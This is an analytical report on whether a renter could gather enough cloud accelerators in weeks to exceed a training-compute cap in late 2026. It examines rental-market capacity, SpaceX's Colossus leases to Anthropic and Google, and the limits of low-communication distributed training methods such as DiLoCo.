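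Intrator also said that CoreWeave could sell all its capacity immediately but was choosing to hold some back, according to Gulf News (2026). This matters for a surge because chips held back are unsold capacity that no listing would show. The reserve might be installed chips or clusters due in 2027 that CoreWeave hopes to rent out at higher prices. The second seems more likely, since an installed chip loses money every hour it sits unrented, while waiting to sell next year's capacity costs nothing yet.

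Nebius is in a similar position. Its customers signed longer contracts at higher prices in the third quarter of 2026 and paid more in advance, according to CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026). Their prepayments covered more than the capital cost of the capacity they ordered, up from 50 to 60% of it in the previous quarter. A surge renter would have to outbid customers willing to finance the data centers they rent from, while offering Nebius a few weeks of income instead of several years.

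### How many accelerators the clouds rent out

Nobody appears to publish the share of accelerators offered for rent that have no customer, but one can estimate a plausible range from the size of the world's stock.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian summary of the same work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by the end of June 2026 and 41 million by the end of September. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year. Starting from the roughly 4 million sold in the last quarter of 2025, that growth would bring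 the total to a similar 31 million by the end of June.

Allowing three months for installation, about 32 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of September 2026, and roughly half a million more were coming online every week. The 30-day order is therefore no larger than one week's worldwide additions, but other customers reserved those chips months earlier.

Only some of the working chips are for rent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the world total and expected slightly more than half of its AI computing to go to its cloud business in 2026, including the part that runs Google's own models for business customers. Meta had about a tenth and has no cloud division, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had about 36%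 of the world total between them, and they rent out much of it but use some themselves.

If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out four-fifths of their chips and Google rents out half, their rental chips make up about 41% of the world total. CoreWeave's 1.6 million add another 5%, and the smaller neoclouds bring the rental fleet to around half of all working accelerators. The four-fifths figure is a guess, so the estimate below uses a range of 40 to 60% for the rental share.

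A few tenants use much of the rental fleet. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and both have expanded quickly since.

### An estimate of unsold capacity

The most uncertain number is the share of the rental fleet that has no customer. One way to estimate it is from the time a chip sits empty between leases. If the average lease lasts two years, a gap of a day and a half means 0.2% of the fleet is empty at any time, a gap of a week means 1%, and a gap of three weeks means 3%. All three gaps are assumptions, and the longest also allows for some chips that providers hold back on purpose.

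| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from sale to operation | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| Working accelerators, end of September 2026 | 25 million | 32 million | 36 million |
| Share that clouds rent out | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Rental fleet | 10 million | 16 million | 22 million |
| Share of the fleet with no customer | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| Unsold capacity | 20,000 | 160,000 | 650,000 |
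| Compared with the 488,000-chip order | 4% | 33% | 133% |

All chip counts are in H100-equivalents. The true figure for late 2026 probably lies between the low and middle estimates. A gap of three weeks is hard to believe when customers are paying years in advance and SemiAnalysis couldn't find 64 chips. But SemiAnalysis was looking for older Nvidia chips in the spring, and the hyperscalers may keep reserves that brokers don't see, so the low estimate could be too pessimistic.

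Even the high estimate would not show that a renter could get enough chips for a frontier training run, because it is a worldwide total. It includes Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's accelerators in China as well as Nvidia's GPUs, and nobody could rent all of them within a few weeks. If CoreWeave had the same share of unsold chips as everyone else, it would have about 16,000 unsold H100-equivalents in the middle case and 47,000 in the high case, spread over many sites.

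The 90-day version of the reference run needs 163,000 H100s, about equal to the middle estimate of unsold capacity worldwide. A lab that wanted only to match the frontier of mid-2025 might need 20,000 to 80,000 for 60 days. That is still between an eighth and a half of the middle estimate, but a well-connected buyer might be able to rent the lower end of that range.

If renters can draw only on unsold capacity, the first premise fails for the reference run in the market of late 2026, but it holds for much smaller runs. About 500 H100s could reach a cap of 1e24 FLOP in two months. They are a tiny fraction of even the low estimate of unsold capacity, although finding them might have taken some time at the worst of the shortage.

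### How a glut would change the answer

The rental market can change quickly. SemiAnalysis compares the shortage of 2026 with one in 2023 and 2024, and between the two, providers were competing for customers. In the autumn of 2026, investors were already worried about another reversal. CoreWeave's shares fell about 42% in the month before its third-quarter results, partly because of fears that AI spending was slowing. But Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

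Even a small glut would make the reference run possible on paper. At the middle estimate of 16 million rentable H100-equivalents, the 30-day order would take 3% of the fleet and the 60-day order 1.5%. If 10% were unsold, a renter could choose from 1.6 million. If the fleet grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the share required for the 30-day order would fall to 1.2% by September 2027. This decline applies only to a fixed run of 5e26 FLOP, because the largest runs have been growing faster than the fleet.

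Sellers would also become less selective in a glut. CoreWeave's net interest expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $846 million, about four times its operating income. A company with debts like that can't afford to leave chips idle for long, so it would probably consider a two-month lease to an unfamiliar customer that it would turn away today.

If demand for inference fell, operators would probably take their older chips out of service first, and those chips might suit a training run well. Epoch estimates that one GB300 can do as much inference for AI agents as eight H200s, though its advantage in basic arithmetic is much smaller. SemiAnalysis considers H100s good value for training even now.

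Even in a glut, much of the idle capacity would already be sold. Tenants with offtake contracts would keep paying for clusters they no longer needed, and providers could not rent those clusters to anyone else. The tenants would have a strong incentive to sublet them cheaply.

A compute cap could itself cause a glut. According to Epoch, OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. If a cap ruled out the largest training runs, the labs would need fewer chips for research. They could easily use the spare chips to serve customers if the market were as tight as in 2026. But if demand were weaker, the chips' owners would be trying to rent them out just after the agreement came into force, and governments that had judged the risk of a surge by the 2026 shortage would have underestimated it.

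## Capacity in use that could change hands

There are too few unsold chips for the reference run, but far more chips are already in use. The 30-day order of 488,000 H100-equivalents is about 1.5% of the accelerators working worldwide in late 2026. The first premise could still hold if the companies that control those accelerators gave up a small share of them within weeks. How fast the chips could change hands depends on who controls them and on what terms.

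### From serving users to training

The quickest route is for a lab that serves users on its accelerators to stop serving some users and train a model on the freed chips. This needs no contract, and it isn't surge renting because the lab rents no additional chips. But the lab could also free those chips for someone else to use.

At the end of 2025, the 60-day order would have taken 28% of the chips that OpenAI used to serve users. OpenAI wouldn't have needed to use those, because its research chips were more than enough for the 30-day order. The biggest labs could therefore break a loosely monitored cap with chips they already control, so renting matters mostly for everyone else.

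Labs can change how much computing their users consume almost overnight. When Anthropic gained new capacity in May 2026, it raised several usage limits and dropped its tighter peak-hour limits on two plans, all on the same day, according to its announcement *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It had been rationing use before then, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes paying customers who regularly hit message caps and slowdowns at busy times. A lab could bring such limits back just as quickly to free chips for a forbidden run.

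It would lose a lot of business by doing so. Analysts at the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, in a report summarized by Tom's Hardware, assumed that each dollar of inference computing brings in three dollars of revenue, based on public statements by Dario Amodei. If that ratio is right, a lab that diverted 351 million H100-hours, worth $1.05 billion at $3 an hour, would lose about $3.2 billion in sales. It would also permanently lose some of the customers it turned away.

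Not every inference fleet can train a large model. An operator can serve users from many small groups of chips that hardly communicate with one another, so it has less reason to pay for a fast network connecting all the groups. Chips that are idle only at night are also of little use, because a training run needs the same chips around the clock.

### Reclaiming, subletting and ending leases

A cloud provider can sometimes move spot capacity to another customer within minutes, but the volume is limited. Spot capacity could cover the 30-day order only if spot customers held about 3% of the rental fleet and every provider reclaimed all of it for the same renter. Spot capacity was scarce in 2026, and the reclaimed chips would be spread across many sites.

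A tenant can sublet its chips or sell its lease. The handover can be quick because the chips are already running. But the tenant usually needs the provider's consent, and the provider may have borrowed money based on that tenant's credit. Few tenants have enough chips for a frontier run, and those that do are mostly AI labs with users to serve.

The price of a buyout depends on what the tenant does with the chips. A lab that earns three dollars for every dollar of rent would want about $3.2 billion to give up enough chip time for the reference run, plus compensation for lost customers. A tenant with little use for its cluster might accept just enough to recover its rent.

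GPUs can also change hands when leases expire. If the average lease lasts two years, leases on about 150,000 H100-equivalents end each week, and a renter who outbid every existing tenant for a little over three weeks could fill the 30-day order. The real weekly number is surely much lower, because many of the largest leases are recent and have years left.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of the two companies' filings, reports that SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, describes its cloud contracts as typically lasting three years and allowing either party to end them on 90 days' notice. Ninety days is too slow for a surge, since a two-month run would end five months after the notice. But the clause weakens the tenant's position in a buyout, because a tenant that will lose its chips in 90 days anyway can only ask to be compensated for those 90 days.

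All these routes except the first tend to yield chips in small lots from many parties. An owner that leases out an entire site can transfer hundreds of thousands of chips in one deal, as SpaceX did in May 2026.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center in Memphis. The site had over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power, and Anthropic expected access within the month.

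The deal was larger than the announcement suggested. According to the prospectus for SpaceX's planned public share offering, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to lease capacity at both Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity was being added. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. A later version of the prospectus put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs, and *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the same figure.

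The full term was worth nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), but the deal bound the parties for only about six months. According to the final prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, neither party could give notice to end the deal in the first three months, and the notice period was 90 days. Musk called the deal a 180-day lease. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computing power back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

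A neocloud with debts would rarely agree to such a short lease, but SpaceX trains its own models and wanted to remain free to change its plans. A surge renter would therefore probably do better to approach an AI developer that owns its data centers, such as SpaceX or Meta, than an ordinary cloud company.

The lease was about as large as the 30-day order, measured in H100-equivalents. Mirae Asset's analysts estimated that Colossus 1 had roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. If each GB200 counts as 2.3 H100s, the same as a B200, that is 246,000 H100-equivalents. The other 105,000 or so GPUs were presumably at Colossus 2, which Tom's Hardware describes as all Blackwell. They would add about 240,000, for a total of nearly 490,000.

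SpaceX was due to hand over all of this by the end of June, within eight weeks of the announcement. This schedule is the best evidence so far that an order of this size can be filled in weeks. However, the eight weeks don't include the negotiations before May 6, which would count toward a renter's breakout time.

SpaceX's report for the third quarter of 2026 shows one unnamed customer paying about $1.68 billion a month, and Bloomberg later identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This was more than the original monthly fee, so SpaceX had probably supplied the original capacity and begun to add more.

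Anthropic's computing contracts with SpaceX kept growing. Documents for Anthropic's share sale that Reuters saw in September put their maximum value at $84.5 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The maximum had risen to $120.5 billion in Anthropic's registration statement of October 26. The monthly fee would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

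### SpaceX's lease to Google

On June 5, SpaceX disclosed a second large lease, this one to Google. According to the filing, as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, about $30.4 billion in total, for roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. If SpaceX had not supplied all the GPUs by September 30, it would have one more month. If it still fell short, Google could end the lease immediately or keep the GPUs it had for a proportionally lower fee, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

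| | Anthropic, June 2026 terms | Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | about 325,000 | – | about 110,000 |
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Full capacity due | end of June 2026 | December 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
| Earliest notice, by either party | after three months | January and March 2027 | 2027 |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
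| Latest end | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Maximum total | about $45 billion | $120.5 billion | about $30 billion |

Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power but still needed to rent more. A spokesperson called the lease short-term "bridge capacity" for a Google AI agent platform, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*.

Delivery to Google was slower than to Anthropic. SpaceX allowed itself nearly 17 weeks to supply half as many GPUs as Colossus 1 contains, perhaps because it had yet to install some of them. Google also pays more, about $11.50 per GPU-hour compared with $5.30 under Anthropic's June terms. The GPUs it rents are probably newer on average, but that is still about twice the price Silicon Data reported for a B200 in August. Even a customer with Google's credit apparently had to pay a large premium to get so much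 capacity at a few months' notice.

According to Musk, as reported in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026), Google was paying the full fee by late November and wanted more capacity. A newcomer who approached SpaceX in December 2026 would therefore have competed with two of the richest buyers in the industry. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could give notice before January, so none of Anthropic's chips could come free before April 2027 unless the two companies agreed otherwise.

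### A reference run on Colossus 1

Suppose that a surge renter had leased Colossus 1 instead of Anthropic. If all 220,000 GPUs count as H100s and reach 40% utilization, the reference run takes

5e26 ÷ (220,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.4) ≈ 5.7 million seconds ≈ 66 days

At 30%, which is more realistic for a team new to the site, the run takes 89 days. The renter would also pay for time it didn't need, because under the June terms it would owe about six months' rent. At Anthropic's average price per GPU, six months of Colossus 1 alone would cost around $5 billion, nearly five times the $1.05 billion in the earlier table. However, the renter could use the remaining months to serve the finished model to customers.

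The calculation treats a mixed cluster as uniform. When training a large model, all the chips usually finish one step before any starts the next, so the fast chips wait for the slow ones. Tom's Hardware calls this the straggler effect and cites it as a main reason xAI struggled to train on Colossus 1. It adds that xAI's utilization was reportedly just 11%. At 11%, the run would take 242 days, far too long for a surge.

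However, the mix of chips can't explain a figure as low as 11%. About 200,000 of the 220,000 GPUs do arithmetic at the same speed. If the 20,000 GB200s slowed down to match them, the site would do the work of 220,000 H100s instead of 246,000, and its utilization would fall from 40% to about 36%. A renter could also leave out the GB200s and finish the training run on the other GPUs in 73 days.

If the 11% is accurate, something else must have held xAI back. The figure may include hours when chips had no work, in which case it would be a poor guide to what a renter could achieve. A figure that low would be normal if xAI was mostly doing reinforcement learning, for which Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20%. But the network may have been the cause, and then the renter would have the same problem.

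*SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data center campuses at once. But Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles from the other two, and the network delays between them were too long. Aging network equipment made the delays worse. The other campuses also had newer, more uniform chips, which the older ones at Colossus 1 would have slowed down. SpaceX decided that the site would be worth more to it as a rental.

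Later headlines went further than Ludlow's report. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, sums up the report by saying that SpaceX couldn't make the site work for its own models. But Ludlow mainly describes difficulty joining three sites, and a renter of Colossus 1 alone would not need the long links between them. Colossus 1 was also the original Grok cluster, so xAI presumably trained earlier models there. If Grok 4 was one of them, xAI has already completed the reference run at the site once.

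Colossus 2 may be the better precedent. The roughly 105,000 GPUs that Anthropic leased there could finish the reference run in about 61 days at 40% utilization, assuming they are all Blackwell chips on one network. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it signed the lease, so the chips were part of its main training site, not left over from an old one. SpaceX says the leased capacity includes high-speed connections built for AI, according to robonomics in *SpaceX*, though a seller would be expected to say that.

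### Why the lease may not be repeatable

Anthropic announced that it would use Colossus 1 to serve subscribers, which is easier than training a model. An inference system can run a separate copy of the model on each small group of chips, so mixed chips and a slow network don't matter much. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has trained a frontier model on any of the rented GPUs.

This matters less for an established lab than for a newcomer. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Such a lab can move its users to the rented site and train on the better clusters this frees up, so the rented chips help even if they are poorly suited to training. A newcomer has no users to move, so it needs a rented site that can handle the training run.

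SpaceX also rents to at least one company that is still training its models. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports a lease to Reflection AI, a startup that hopes to compete with the leading labs. So SpaceX does not limit its rentals to inference customers or to companies that already have a frontier model.

A more serious reason for doubt is that SpaceX didn't give up much when it leased out Colossus 1. Mirae Asset's analysts found that xAI had already moved its main training work to Colossus 2, and the site may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed. SpaceX could also replace the leased capacity unusually quickly. It states in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it brought the first part of Colossus 2 online in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. Most owners of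 a large cluster are still using it and would need much longer to build another.

This suggests that a whole site becomes available mainly when its owner has just moved to a newer one. Such moves should recur with each new generation of chips, but a surge renter can't choose when they happen. The renter needs a move to coincide with its decision to break the cap, and must reach the owner before another customer does.

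Rivalry, at least, does not seem to be an obstacle. Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" earlier in 2026, but SpaceX still leased it the site. Musk explained that he had met Anthropic's executives and none had set off his "evil detector". He might have wanted to know more if the customer had been an unknown company or a foreign government.

### Would a compute cap free training clusters?

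A cap could free up the capacity a surge renter needs, because labs would have less use for the clusters they built for large training runs.

How much computing a cap on training runs would free depends on where the limit is set. If final runs use a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, and research uses half of its total, a cap that bans only the largest final runs would free at most about 5% of its chips on average, or 87,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A limit as low as 1e24 FLOP would also rule out many experiments. If it stopped all research, it would free about half of OpenAI's chips, or 870,000 H100-equivalents.

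The averages understate the problem because labs do final training runs in bursts. A lab may need 200,000 chips for two or three months, then none for final runs until its next model. A cap that took effect just before a run would leave the whole cluster without its planned work, and a surge renter would want that kind of cluster.

The usual reply is that inference would absorb the chips, and the events of 2026 support it. Colossus 1, a training site, lost its training work and went to a customer that needed it for inference. Anthropic's monthly commitment to SpaceX then grew about two and a half times in five months. SpaceX told US regulators that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX had a reason to say so, since it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic and need not publish the contracts. But Google's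 request for more capacity suggests SpaceX was right.

The quantities also support the reply. If OpenAI and Anthropic have doubled their computing since the end of 2025, as the rest of the world has, and use half of it for research, a complete halt to research at both labs would free about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. The world normally adds that much in about six weeks, and nearly all the capacity being added in late 2026 had buyers. Buyers might take longer than six weeks to absorb the freed chips, because customers usually sign for new capacity months ahead, but a few months should be enough if demand stays strong.

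Demand for AI might not stay strong under a cap. People use more AI partly because the models keep improving, and a cap is meant to slow that improvement. Demand could still keep growing for some time, because labs could make their models more useful with better methods and smaller training runs, and many businesses have yet to adopt existing models. Nobody has tested this, and investors who expected slower progress might cut their spending before customers did.

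Labs would also differ in how many of their freed chips they could use themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have users waiting and could use most of the chips immediately. A developer with large training clusters and fewer users, as xAI was before the lease, would have to find renters. Existing customers would probably get the first offer, so an unknown renter would have to outbid them or hope they preferred to wait for newer chips.

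Even if inference absorbed every freed chip, that would mainly keep outsiders from getting the chips. A former training cluster that now serves users still has its fast network, and its operator could return it to training by tightening usage limits. A lab that wanted to break the cap would control more suitable chips than it needed, and a state that could persuade or order the lab to hand them over would not need the rental market.

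## Whether scattered rented chips can train one model

The second premise is that the rented chips can train one model together. An order of 200,000 chips might be in one building or spread across two hundred. The difference hardly matters for serving users, but in training all the chips update the same model, so they have to keep exchanging results. The speed of the links between them therefore matters as much as the number of chips.

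### How a training run divides its work

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, work out how each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) should change, and update the model. Researchers call these proposed changes gradients. A frontier model is far too large for one chip, so developers combine several ways of splitting the work.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications between chips. The chips must combine their partial results inside every layer of the network, so they need the fastest links available. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) advises keeping this traffic within one server.

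Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different block of layers, and each group passes its results to the next. This requires less communication, but still too much for ordinary internet links. Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model split into 32 stages. Sending the results for one sequence of text to the next stage takes about 5 seconds at 100 megabits per second, compared with 5.6 milliseconds on a data center network. One pass through all 32 stages takes about three minutes instead of 180 milliseconds, and training needs hundreds of thousands of passes.

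Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. It is the natural way to join distant sites because the groups only need to average their gradients once per step. Within each site, the chips still use tensor and pipeline parallelism, so each site needs its own fast network.

### How long one exchange takes

Suppose that several sites train a model with one trillion parameters and send each gradient as a 2-byte number. One full set of gradients is then 2 terabytes (TB). The usual way to average them is a ring all-reduce. The sites form a ring and cut the gradients into pieces. The pieces travel around the ring once while each site adds its own numbers, then a second time to deliver the totals to everyone. With N sites, each one sends

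2 × (N − 1)/N × 2 TB

which is 3.6 TB for ten sites and approaches 4 TB for many. At 100 gigabits per second, 4 TB takes 320 seconds. Using both directions of every link at once would halve that.

To finish in 60 days, the run would have to complete a training step about every 14 seconds, but each exchange takes 320 seconds. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, so a run of 5e26 FLOP would put about 83 trillion tokens through this model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes that the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the amount of data. By that rule, each batch would hold about 220 million tokens, and the run would need some 370,000 steps. With one exchange per step, communication alone would take nearly four years.

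Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, find a similar mismatch for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients total 1.34 TB per training step, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider ten seconds a reasonable step length. They estimate that serving users needs only about 1.4 MB per second for a group of 72 GPUs, which is why some proposals would limit the links between chips to prevent training.

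The obvious remedy is to exchange updates less often. The table shows communication time as a multiple of computing time. If the value is below 1, the chips could in principle send one update while computing the next.

| Link at each site | Time for one exchange | Every step | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, 4-bit updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 3,200 seconds | 229 | 2.3 | 0.57 |
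| 100 gigabits per second | 320 seconds | 23 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 1 terabit per second | 32 seconds | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

At 100 gigabits per second, exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total communication time from four years to two weeks. If the chips sat idle during every exchange, the 60-day run would take 74 days.

These figures are for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. The amount of computation depends on these active parameters, but the sites have to exchange updates for all the parameters. If the example model had the same number of active parameters but ten times as many in total, every communication time in the table would be ten times longer. At 100 gigabits per second, the sites could then keep up only by combining rare exchanges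 with compressed updates.

### From DiLoCo to its successors

Training with rare exchanges isn't mathematically the same as ordinary training, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed that a method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) could keep the drift manageable. It builds on federated learning, which trains a model on data spread over many phones or other devices.

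In DiLoCo, all sites start from the same parameters. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own data, then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The sites average these differences:

average difference = (1/M) × Σ (old parameters − new parameters at site m)

where M is the number of sites. They then treat the average as if it were one large gradient. An optimizer with momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the previous updates, applies the gradient to the shared model, and the next round begins. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.

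DiLoCo reduces total traffic by a factor of H, but the sites must still send everything at once at the end of each round. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) exchanges a different part of the model at each step while training continues. With 4-bit updates, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). SparseLoCo (2025) sends only the largest 1 in 64 values and saves the rest for later rounds.

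In all these versions, every site still has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes that requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more data. A group that fails can rejoin later. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes a different requirement by letting the copies of the model differ slightly even after an exchange.

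*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used its method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. In simulations of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198.

### How much quality is lost

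The evidence on model quality is mixed. Epoch AI, drawing on a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales, finds that going from one group of chips to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute to match the performance of a single cluster. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also describes a tradeoff in which reducing communication makes averaging worse.

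Google found almost no drop in performance with eight groups. In the largest test described in full in its paper, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks with the new method and 70.1% with the ordinary one. Models with up to 9 billion parameters also matched their counterparts trained the ordinary way. These results may not contradict Epoch's figure, because a 1.5-fold difference in compute would probably change such averages only slightly.

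Google also found that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which would help a renter. But the 5-billion-parameter test used about 3e22 FLOP, 1/17,000 of the reference run, so it would not have revealed a weakness that appears only in much larger models.

### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest training run over ordinary internet links. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 took part in total.

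| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Sites or participants | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | up to 14 | 82% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | – | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | up to 20 | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5e21 | – | – |

The finished Covenant model scored a respectable 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. However, LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and the comparison doesn't control for better data. A run that works technically can also still produce a poor model. Consilience scored 24.2% on the same four-choice test, about as well as guessing.

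The 94.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give. Participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, supposedly over links of at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. With the compression they describe, one participant's update comes to about 16 gigabits, which would take 143 seconds to upload. Downloading the updates from the other 19 participants would take about ten minutes. Either the real links were much faster or the chips were idle for longer. Adding participants would also lengthen the downloads, since each one has to download an update from every other.

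Splitting the model itself over the internet wastes more computing power. A dashboard snapshot of an 8-billion-parameter run by Pluralis shows 4.27 tokens per second for each unit of computing power, 37% less than the 6.74 for a single server of eight H100s. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports a loss of about 20% in an earlier test on a 1-billion-parameter model. The newest run that Pluralis lists in *What is Agora?*, from September 2026, was a test of its systems and used about a hundredth of Covenant's compute.

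Press accounts can make these efforts sound larger than they are. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, describes Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter run as spread across thousands of GPUs. A snapshot of the run shows 61 nodes with the combined peak speed of about 29 H100s, 92% of it supplied by Pluralis, though the run may have grown later.

The reference run needs about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Even Marin, a university-led project that began at Stanford, planned a much larger run than the internet runs, using 11 racks of chips in a conventional cluster. It started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the planned compute as 2.7e24 FLOP over three months, nearly six times Covenant's. Pretraining was due to finish on December 1, according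 to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and calculated that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. But between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in early 2026, the compute used in the largest internet run grew only about eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year, which is too slow to close the gap.

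This gap is weaker evidence against surge renting than it seems. Epoch thinks that internet training is technically feasible at frontier scale and that the people doing it can't gather enough chips. Covenant never had more than about 370 H100-equivalents if every participant brought the minimum. A state or a rich company could pay for far more. But nobody has tested these methods at anything near the necessary size, and a surge renter would be the first to do so, with a billion dollars at stake.

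### A few large sites with dedicated links

Large companies can also connect their own data centers with dedicated fiber. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate path from training by communities over the internet. Dedicated fiber requires no new algorithm if the links are fast enough for ordinary data parallelism.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia tested a similar approach on a 340-billion-parameter model, with two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch also sketched a network of 23 sites and 4,800 km of fiber that could train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. It would lengthen a 100-day run by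 five days at most.

For the trillion-parameter example, keeping each exchange to 5% of a 14-second step would take about 23 terabits per second of bandwidth in each direction. The renter would not have time to lay cables with that capacity, which need permits, trenches and switches. It would have to rent sites that are already linked, in practice all from one hyperscaler. Microsoft is building a network between its largest AI data centers so that they can train one model together, but its own tenants will presumably want those sites first.

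Owning the sites does not guarantee success either, as SpaceX's trouble with its three campuses showed. Distance alone can hardly explain the network delays there, since light crosses 10 miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond. More likely, the aging network equipment caused them, or SpaceX was trying to split the work in a way that needed more communication than data parallelism does. A renter with a few weeks to connect unfamiliar sites could easily run into similar trouble.

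### Mixing chips and providers

A renter who takes whatever is available will end up with different kinds of chips, and in ordinary training the faster ones wait for the slower ones. For example, a cluster might be half H100s and half B200s, which are 2.3 times as fast. If every chip gets equal work, the B200s sit idle for more than half of each step, and the cluster reaches only 61% of its chips' combined speed.

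Differences in chip speed can be balanced by giving faster chips more data. This is fairly easy when each site has only one kind of chip, because each site can process a share of the batch that matches its speed. It is much harder when a site mixes chips, because those that jointly hold one copy of the model may differ in memory as well as speed.

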